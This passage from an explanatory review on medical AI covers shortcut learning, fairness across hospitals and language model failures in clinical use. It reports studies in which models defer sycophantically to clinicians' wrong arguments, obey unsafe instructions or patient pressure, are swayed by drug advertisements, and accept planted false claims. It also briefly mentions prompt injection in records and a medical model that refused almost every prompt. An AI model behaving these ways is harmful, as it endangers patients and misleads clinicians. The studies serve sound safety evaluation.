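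These percentages overstate the reversal. Each is the size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, a much weaker condition than the best model becoming the worst. The chest X-ray figure is for the subset of 55,000, which had a correlation of −0.46, so many of the better models would still have done relatively well. The result for 40,000 X-rays, 56% of the total, is closer to what Ghassemi described. Even there, the correlation doesn't show how many more errors the best model made than the others.

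The comparison with the most-missed X-rays tests whether OODSelect had merely collected hard cases. For large subsets it clearly had not, because at 40,000 X-rays the ranking held among the hardest but reversed among those OODSelect chose. The comparison is less informative for small subsets. The correlation of 0.00 among the 1,000 hardest X-rays probably means that nearly every model got all of them wrong, leaving no differences to correlate.

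Wrong labels are harder to rule out. A better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, so mislabelled X-rays would produce a negative correlation even if no model relied on a shortcut. They are unlikely to make up half the collection, but they could account for part of the effect.

### What a subset chosen by its results can prove

An algorithm that searches 71,433 X-rays for a reversal can find one by chance, at least in a small subset. Only the correlation among the held-out models is therefore evidence of a real pattern, because chance errors by the models used in the search would not recur in others. The reversal persisted, though less strongly, when the held-out models came from different families of network. Something in these X-rays evidently leads many models trained on the same data to make similar errors. A shared shortcut is a plausible cause, but the search doesn't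 identify one.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested their result on held-out models but not on held-out patients, so it doesn't show that a new group of patients would have the same problem. It also doesn't give hospitals a rule for recognising the next patient at risk. That would require describing the group without relying on the models' errors, then testing the description on new patients.

The team first compared the subset with the full collection. The two differed significantly in sex, race, the presence of support devices and one category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs). But the paper reports that category in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full collection, so it can't define the subset by itself. The paper also claims that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest, but differences in who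 belongs to the subset are weak support for that. A direct test would measure every model's accuracy in all patients with those conditions.

The preprint's abstract says that accuracy on the line is "often" the result of combining different kinds of patients. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version says only that it "can be", which fits the evidence better. The method needs hundreds of models trained on the same data, so a hospital could not use it to check a single product it had bought.

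### Race, sex and age as cues

Demographic groups are easier to study because some records identify them. A model may also be able to identify them from an image alone. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on X-rays from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe that a person cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

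The team could not find out which features the networks used to recognise race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. One ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. The networks still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

Other kinds of data give mixed results. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately, and not reliably at other institutions. The models seemed to infer race from known differences between the patient groups. The result from chest X-rays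 may therefore not apply to every type of scan.

As with the network that recognised hospitals, the fact that a model can recognise race doesn't show that diagnostic models rely on race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that they do, citing earlier studies in which such models performed unequally across racial groups, but they did not test this in their own experiments.

Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information diagnostic networks encoded. Networks that encoded more of it also had larger gaps between groups in the share of sick patients they missed. For age and the label "no finding", the correlation between encoding and the gap was 0.82 across models. This is consistent with shortcut learning, though the encoding and the gap could have a common cause, such as a disease that looks different in older patients.

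### Fairness at one hospital and at the next

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, some with methods intended to remove demographic shortcuts. In Boston, several of these methods nearly closed the gap between groups with little loss of AUROC. The team then tested the models on X-rays combined from five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally also had a higher AUROC on the combined set.

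Fairness did not carry over as reliably. The team examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. In five, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another three the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for pleural effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the evidence on race comes from just two hospitals.

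A gap can open at a new hospital because the change affects one group more than the other:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

One model trained at Stanford wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate there. In a test in Boston, that error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. More work on fairness at Stanford would not have helped, because the model had hardly any gap there.

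Across 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original site. The paper reports extremely small p-values, one around 10⁻⁹³, but they appear to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results. The direction of the finding is credible, but the p-values exaggerate its certainty.

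### Whether removing demographic information helps patients

The case for removing a demographic input such as race is strongest when its link to a disease is local. Race may predict a disease at one hospital because of poverty or access to care, and that link can differ in another city or decade. A model that relies on race could then miss disease more often in one group. Results from new sites support removal in such cases.

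It may not be possible to remove racial information from an X-ray completely. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate it, since it survived every reasonable filter they tried. Yang and colleagues changed what the network learned instead of editing the image, which reduced the racial information the network encoded. The two findings are compatible because a network can learn to rely less on information that is still in its input.

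Some demographic information is also medically relevant. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would estimate that risk badly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on an attribute should match the attribute's causal effect. This is sensible but difficult when nobody knows the size of that effect.

Equal error rates can also conflict with accurate risk estimates. In the earlier prevalence example, the same sensitivity and specificity gave a PPV of 47% at one prevalence and 14% at the other. If those were two groups of patients, their error rates would be equal, but a single predicted risk for all flagged patients would be wrong for at least one group. In the Boston data, models for "no finding" with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

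If a model's sensitivity is 90% in one group and 80% in another, lowering the first to 80% closes the gap but helps no patient. Developers who remove demographic information should therefore report sensitivity and calibration for each group before and after the change. Removal is worthwhile if the model improves for the worse-served group and its predicted risks remain accurate enough for the decision.

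### Why small groups give uncertain estimates

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of sick patients in the group. If a model finds 800 of 1,000 sick patients, the estimate is 80% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 82%. If it finds 16 of 20, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval runs from 58% to 92%. A group of 1,000 patients contains only 20 sick ones if the prevalence is 2%.

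Combining attributes such as race and sex quickly shrinks the groups. Asian women account for 1.5% of the 357,167 Boston X-rays, and 3.4% of all X-rays show a pneumothorax. If the rate is the same among Asian women, about 180 of their X-rays show one, and a test set with 15% of the data would contain about 27 of those. Yang and colleagues limited their main comparisons to groups with enough patients, such as White men and Black women.

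When a patient group has few cases, it can be hard to tell a serious failure from chance variation. If a hospital tests 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level and the model works equally well in all of them, the probability of at least one false warning is 64%.

Small groups also mislead developers who use them to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes searches in which a minority group had only two validation cases. A model that guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right, so at least one of 20 models guessing independently almost certainly will. In that study, validation results overestimated how well the corrected models did on new data and sometimes pointed to the wrong settings.

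Pooling data from several hospitals gives larger samples, but it can hide a difference in error rates between patient groups that occurs at only one hospital. Some groups are still too small to analyze after pooling. Gichoya and colleagues left out Native American patients for this reason, so their study has no estimate for that group.

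## How language models fail in clinical use

Researchers can compare a classifier's errors across groups of patients because they can check each prediction against a label. But a language model's summary of a hospital stay might contain 60 statements, two of them wrong, and leave out the one fact the next doctor needed. Before calculating an error rate, researchers have to decide whether to count errors per statement or per summary.

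Language models fail for many of the same reasons as classifiers. They can do badly on notes unlike their training data, and they can rely on cues that have nothing to do with the patient. But they are harder to test. A pneumonia classifier takes only chest X-rays, so a hospital can test it on a representative sample, whereas no test set covers everything staff might type into a language model, such as a misspelt question or a doctor's wrong guess. A language model's errors are also harder to spot, because it writes an invented blood result as fluently as a real one.

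Testing is also harder because many hospitals use a model that runs on the supplier's servers, and the supplier can replace it with a version the hospital has never tested. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a harmful answer appears in 5% of runs, a tester who asks the question ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

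### Invented and missing facts in summaries

Language models sometimes fabricate facts (often called hallucination), but in medical summaries they more often leave facts out. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared physicians' ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning to those written by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

| Average errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
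|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models left out more than twice as much as the physicians did. The small differences in fabrication could easily be due to chance. Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications, because a doctor can check a suspicious statement against the record but has to read the whole record to find out what is missing.

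Some omissions have little to do with the model. TechTarget reports that in a ten-week pilot at Stanford, a tool built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries overnight for 11 hospital physicians. According to epocrates, missing information was again the most common problem, at 25%, compared with 20% for factual mistakes and 2% for invented content. Many of the missing items were events that happened after the draft was written, or laboratory results stored outside the notes. Even a better model would not have found these without a better connection to the record.

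False details in summaries written by language models are often small distortions of real ones. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary that listed a patient's moderate heart valve narrowing as "severe", which could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a study of 31 calls about heart attack patients, the model several times recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready.

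Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to 12%, partly because researchers count different things. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives their results as 1.47% of sentences with a hallucination and 3.45% with an omission. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a pilot that counted errors by note instead of by sentence. Of 356 notes drafted from recordings of consultations, 11.5% contained a hallucination, 18% contained an omission, and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The two sets of results could both be right. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 20-sentence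 note has a 26% chance of containing at least one.

The highest hallucination rate per statement comes from a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues on Epic's record-summary tool at seven hospitals, summarised in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The team split 671 summaries into 40,452 short statements, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of them. That figure is a rough estimate, because the detector disagreed with physicians on about 3% of statements in a validation set. If all of those disagreements were false alarms and the same rate held across the full set, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. The detector's true error rate could be larger, since the validation set contained only five summaries.

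Two of the study's other findings don't depend on the detector. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes, and it could not have reported anything that appeared only in the rest. Many old notes are repetitive or irrelevant, so it may have missed less than 94% of the important information. When the team regenerated a summary, the two versions had the same meaning only 38% of the time, so two doctors treating the same patient could read different accounts of the same record.

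### Answers that follow the clinician's opinion

Doctors who consult a model about a difficult case often mention a diagnosis they already have in mind. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's answer. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations that differed in how much intermediate reasoning the model generated before answering.

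The researchers tested each configuration on three versions of every case, running each version 20 times. The first version contained only the case. The second added an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the expert's recommended next steps. For the third, misleading version, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

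On average, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's own list 20.4 percentage points more often after the expert's input and 5.4 points less often after the misleading input. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after the misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without intermediate reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

The 20-point gain exaggerates the benefit. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could improve its score by copying, and a doctor who had already thought of the diagnosis would learn nothing new. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. The misleading version is a better test of whether a model can catch a doctor's mistake, because the doctor's list never contained the correct diagnosis. Even GPT-5 without reasoning still listed it in 65% of runs,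 down from 75.5% when it saw the case alone.

The misleading next steps are more worrying. Clinicians rated 246 of them by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. These percentages are consistent with only 27 potentially fatal steps, in which case one step would change a result by almost four percentage points.

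On average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of a model's runs cut this share to 5%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that came from experts. The reduction would be smaller on a ward, because a doctor who asks once sees only one run.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it was right.

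| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o and Llama agreed with nearly everything, so their agreement gave the clinician little information. The reasoning models rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, but they usually kept a wrong one even when given the argument for the right one. If a hospital chooses a model only because bad arguments don't change its answers, good arguments probably won't change them either.

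Giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis also had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning switched in 46% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 17% when the clinician only asserted the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 43% of runs with reasons and in 74% without them. Advice on how to phrase questions for one model could therefore increase errors with another.

Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted uncertainty removed most of the damage from misleading input in the three models tested, without reducing the benefit of expert input. It was less reliable against the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 without reasoning repeated 41% of the potentially fatal steps before the change, and between 37% and 52% with this change or either of two similar ones.

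### Unsafe instructions, pressure and advertisements

A user can also tell a model to do something unsafe. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, tested 20 models on multiple-choice cases. In one, the patient's record recommends repeat blood tests within a week of discharge, but someone asks the model not to arrange them because staff are busy. Two of the four options are unsafe. The team tested each case with a neutral request and with six kinds of social pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. They also tested it with and without a short reminder to verify or escalate any request that conflicted with safety.

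| Unsafe choices | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Cases based on real discharge notes | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The widely reported fall from 16.6% to 10.1% mostly reflects the invented cases. There were 501 of these and only 100 based on discharge notes, according to Market Business News's description of the version published in *Communications Medicine*. With equal numbers of each, the rate without a reminder would have been about 29%. The discharge cases are closer to hospital work, and a quarter of the answers to them were unsafe even with the reminder.

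The reminder may also work partly as a hint. It told the model to verify or escalate, and the safe options included confirming an allergy and escalating for guidance, so a model could match the wording without assessing the danger. The effect could be smaller in ordinary use, where there is no list of options to match. Safety instructions produced only limited and inconsistent improvement on MedGuard, a benchmark of 1,000 medical safety questions, according to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026).

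The main problem was that the models carried out unsafe requests regardless of who made them, although Omar and colleagues emphasise obedience to authority. Without the reminder, the models chose an unsafe option in 14.3% of runs after a neutral request and 16.0% after an order from a superior, so authority had little to do with most of the unsafe choices.

The study's 10 million outputs also make it look more precise than it is. The invented cases came from 50 templates, which gave about 150 underlying situations that the team repeated with different wording, models and random choices. The reported confidence interval for the reduction, 6.4 to 6.5 points, doesn't account for how much the result might change with a new set of situations. The direction of the effect is much more certain, since the reminder helped 19 of the 20 models.

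*SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated 1,875 emergency consultations in which a patient pushed for care that guidelines advise against. The 20 models tested gave in at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Models agreed to unnecessary scans (39%) more often than to opioid prescriptions (25%), and more capable models were not reliably better at resisting pressure.

Text that nobody intends as an instruction can have a similar effect. Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a drug advertisement before the patient's description. Inc. Russia reports that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic recommended the advertised drug in 35% of answers without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In the preprint, the increase was about 30 percentage points for Google's models and 2 for Anthropic's. The models mostly still chose a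 drug that guidelines allow, and advertisements for unproven drugs had no significant effect. That limits the harm to patients, but a test that checks only whether answers follow the guidelines would not detect the influence.

### False claims already in the notes

A summary can match the record and still be wrong about the patient, because a model that faithfully summarises a note will repeat any false statement in it. Checking the summary against the record catches statements the model invented, but not errors that were already there. Some tools make this check easier. Scout, a record-search system that Gao and colleagues built at Duke University, links each claim to the place in the record it came from, but the link doesn't show whether the note is true.

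*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, published by Omar, Sorin and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, measured how often models accept false medical claims. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes. One altered note advised drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. The researchers also collected 140 health myths from social media and wrote a set of invented cases. They asked each model to identify any false information, first in neutral wording and then with ten kinds of faulty argument attached to the claim.

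Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with the neutral wording, models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those from Reddit. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the overall acceptance rate at about 32%. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the study's size as nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center and others who describe the published paper give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

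Eyal Klang, who co-led the research, concludes that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. The gap between discharge notes and Reddit is weak evidence for this, because the two contained different claims. A myth that circulates widely online has probably been widely corrected there too, and the corrections may be in the training data. Advice invented for one patient's note has no such record of correction, and it appears among many true statements. A stronger test would put the same claim in both settings.

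The faulty arguments come closer to that test because the claim stayed the same. Models accepted the claim more often when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but adding that many people believed it cut acceptance by almost 20 points. In the text models train on, an appeal to popularity may be a sign of misinformation, while a senior doctor's approval usually accompanies correct advice. If so, the models use the wording as a shortcut, much as a classifier uses a hospital's stamp.

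The researchers had asked the models to look for errors. A doctor who asks for a summary gives no such warning, so a model might pass on more false statements in ordinary use. An earlier Mount Sinai study tested six models on 300 cases containing an invented disease, test result or symptom. Without a warning, the models repeated or elaborated on the invention in up to 83% of cases (Medical Economics, 2025). A warning reduced the rate but did not eliminate these errors.

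Most false statements in medical records are honest mistakes, but someone could plant text in a record to manipulate a language model that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection.

### High scores on medical exams

ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* notes that newer models often score above 90% on medical licensing exams. These scores can mislead hospitals for the same reason a high AUROC can. An exam question comes with a short list of options that includes the correct answer, but a real patient's case does not. The question may also have been in the model's training data, or the model may use patterns in how examiners word correct answers.

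One way to detect such cues is to remove the evidence a question depends on. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 four-option questions about X-rays, and still gets 60 right without the X-rays. Guessing would give about 25, so most of its score doesn't depend on the images. The model may still be using real evidence, because the text might mention that the patient is a heavy smoker who has lost weight, which points to lung cancer. A stronger test is to swap in an X-ray that supports a different option. If the model keeps its original answer, it isn't using the image as it should. For text, one similar test is to replace the correct option with "none of these".

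Lopez and colleagues checked for one of these problems, memorised cases, by comparing each model's results on cases published before and after its training data ended. The models did not do consistently better on the older cases, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the results, though this doesn't rule out other cues. The task also gave the models no answer options at the start, which left fewer cues to exploit.

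Some of MedGuard's safety questions use matching cases that differ only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity, which its designers think should not affect the answer. Sixteen models were asked to predict the risk of death or the cost of care, and they scored well if their predictions stayed the same across matching cases. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. The models did better on ordinary medical knowledge questions than on MedGuard's safety questions, so a hospital couldn't infer one score from the other.

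A prediction that changes with a patient's sex or race may still be correct. Sex affects the risk of death from many diseases, and the cost of care can differ by race because some patients receive less care, as the health-cost model described earlier showed. Differences by race in the predicted risk of death are harder to justify, particularly when the models' written explanations gave different weight to the same medical history.

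Language models can also fail to act on facts they know. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models could generate medical misinformation on request even when they had enough information to recognise the request as false. Exams do not measure this failure because their questions rarely ask for something false.

Some researchers have therefore moved to tasks closer to practice. The NOHARM project, from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions, uses 100 real consultations in which primary care doctors asked specialists for advice. In its headline, PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports severe errors in 22% of cases, and the article attributes most of the potential harm to omissions. Record summaries show the same pattern, but here the missing item is a test or treatment the patient needed.

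### Older and newer models

Developers have replaced many of the models in these studies. GPT-4o is several generations old, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released successors to the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models that Lopez and colleagues tested. The 20 models in the obedience study date from 2025 at the latest, because an earlier version of the preprint, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, was public that November.

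Larger and newer models generally did better on some of these tests. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, and those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. Models trained specifically on medical text were not reliably safer. One of them accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

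A model that does well on one of these tests may do badly on another. GPT-4o was the most robust model in the *Lancet Digital Health* study, accepting only 10.6% of false claims. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, it was among the worst, giving up a correct diagnosis almost every time a clinician argued against it. It is therefore risky to assume from a newer model's higher overall scores that it has fixed a particular failure. The obedience study recommends repeating safety tests after every model update, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*.

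### Evidence that the tools help

The best evidence of benefit in these studies concerns paperwork. During the Stanford pilot, physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, which took it below the usual cut-off for clinically significant burnout. The pilot had no comparison group, so other changes over the ten weeks could have contributed. The time saved was small and not statistically significant. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports a larger saving in rehabilitation, where the median time to complete a discharge summary fell from 23 minutes to 10. But reviewers checked 11 of those summaries for safety and found that nine contained at least one error that a therapist had to check, so some of the time saved in writing may be spent on checking.

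The evidence is less encouraging when members of the public use the models. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the largest study so far of people using language models to make medical decisions, which found that the models tended to give them inaccurate and inconsistent information. According to Reuters, people who asked a model about their symptoms made no better decisions than people who used an internet search. Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen even when the model does well on the same cases by itself, so part of the problem must be in how the person and the model communicate.

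## How model errors reach patients

A wrong output harms a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and acts on it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. A missed finding causes harm in much the same way, except that the result is inaction. For example, if a classifier marks a film with a fracture as normal, the doctor may look less carefully and send the patient home.

Most model errors do not go on to harm a patient. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of a language model that advised clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, fully or partly, in 59% of those visits, or about 46 of every 1,000 visits overall. A follow-up review found no patients harmed as a result.

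That is only partly reassuring, because a review can easily miss the effects of an unsuitable drug, and a missed diagnosis may go unnoticed for months. The 59% also doesn't measure how often the advice changed a decision, since some clinicians would have made the same choice without it.

Some systems affect patients without a clinician checking their output first. Scientific American describes software that can adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input, and a Utah pilot in which a chatbot renews prescriptions. People who ask a language model about their own symptoms also have no clinician to check the answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

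### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers usually measure it by giving doctors some wrong advice and comparing their decisions with those of another group. The meaning of the result depends on what the other group received.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians assigned to the group with errors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic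 reasoning than those in the error-free group.

So doctors who have taken a 20-hour course can still be misled by flawed advice. But the trial can't show that flawed advice is worse than no advice, because the comparison group received good advice. If that raised the comparison group's scores, part of the 14-point difference reflects the benefit of good advice rather than harm from flawed advice.

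In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, an AI system suggested diagnoses during each consultation, but doctors in the unaided group never saw its suggestions.

| | Doctors saw the suggestions | Doctors did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 140 | 120 |
| Suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Doctor's first diagnosis made the same error | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |

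Doctors made the model's error 57% of the time when they saw its wrong advice and 40% of the time when they didn't, so the advice doesn't account for all of the 57%. The 40% is presumably because a case that misleads a model often misleads a doctor too. The AI may have caused the 17-point difference, though the difference was not statistically significant. The odds of making the model's error could have been anywhere from slightly lower with the AI to about five times higher.

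Deliberately misleading advice has much larger effects. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 medRxiv preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases from neurological intensive care, with AI advice attached. Physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the researchers steered the advice towards harm, compared with 2.0% when the advice was aligned. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected the manipulation.

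The 47-point gap is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates the effect of the steering. Good advice may have prevented some harmful decisions that doctors would have made unaided, so 2.0% may be lower than their ordinary error rate. The physicians also worked only from a written case, with no colleague, nurse or patient to raise doubts. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed. Doctors can reject bad advice on its merits without suspecting that someone planted it, so the low detection rate overstates the risk of harm. About half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, even though hardly anyone noticed the tampering.

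Some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice from any source that seems competent. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, gave physicians advice on eight chest X-ray cases. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist, according to a summary in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*. The participants were mostly less experienced physicians working through a website, which may have made them more willing to take advice. But if the tendency is general, reminding doctors that a machine can be wrong addresses only part of the problem.

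Habitually following a model can also raise average accuracy while causing new errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians who made 736 paired decisions about dermatology questions. The model was right on about 86% of the questions eligible for the study. Suppose a doctor who would be right on 75 of 100 questions always follows a model that is right on 86, and that their errors are independent. The model corrects about 21 or 22 of the doctor's 25 errors and introduces 10 or 11 new ones, for a net gain of 11 correct answers. But the doctor would have done better alone for the patients affected by the new errors. An average score doesn't reveal these errors, just as it doesn't reveal poor performance on a particular group of patients.

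### When clinicians reject bad advice

Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the treatments the patients had received, but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex treatment decisions, with advice in one of three forms. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand.

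| | Share of decisions that were optimal |
|---|---|
| Always following the AI's recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians shown a simple recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown a less prescriptive form of advice | 42.9% |
| Physicians without AI advice | 47.1% |

Physicians who saw a simple recommendation did much better than the recommendations themselves, and apparently somewhat better than physicians without advice, so they were clearly not just following it. One explanation is that a weak recommendation gives a doctor something definite to criticise and adjust. The less prescriptive advice was meant to leave physicians more room for their own judgement, but it led to significantly worse decisions than the simple recommendation, so softening the advice is not a dependable way to prevent over-reliance.

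These cases had no obvious answer. Sivaraman and colleagues found that unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case. "Optimal" means the treatment the experts preferred, and nobody knows whether real patients would have done better on it.

An experiment at Imperial College London, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, was closer to the conditions of a real ward. In it, 38 intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, read its charts and set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw advice they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had invented it. In two of each physician's six cases, the advised dose was an extreme overdose or underdose.

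The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They asked for a senior opinion on some of the other unsafe recommendations, so in total they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe advice. A researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried to change each physician's mind. Two of the 38, both junior, gave way and accepted unsafe advice they had meant to stop.

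Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch than they would be in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the advice was unsafe, and the physicians knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked longer at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe. But they did not look significantly more at the system's explanation or go back to the patient's chart, so they probably recognised the bad doses from experience, which would not help them catch a wrong dose that looked ordinary.

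Physicians in the simulation also stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If a system made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were unsafe, physicians would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and about 275 safe ones at these rates. Some of the 275 would reflect reasonable disagreement, because doctors in the study prescribed very different doses for the same patient, but a hospital still could not assume that every override had caught an error.

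Rejecting correct AI advice can cause more errors than accepting wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors who examined Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 8% of decisions, the examiner corrected a wrong diagnosis after a correct AI suggestion. In 16%, the examiner disregarded a correct suggestion and was wrong. The published counts imply that the AI was right in about 85% of decisions and the doctors using it in about 74%. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Distrust of the AI does not easily explain this, and they may have had second thoughts about a difficult image.

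The experiments don't support a single figure for how often doctors follow wrong advice. An implausible dose stands out to an intensive care doctor, but a doctor facing an unfamiliar case has little reason to doubt a wrong diagnosis that seems plausible. To find out how well its staff catch a particular model's errors, a hospital has to test them on errors that model makes.

### The cost of overruling a model

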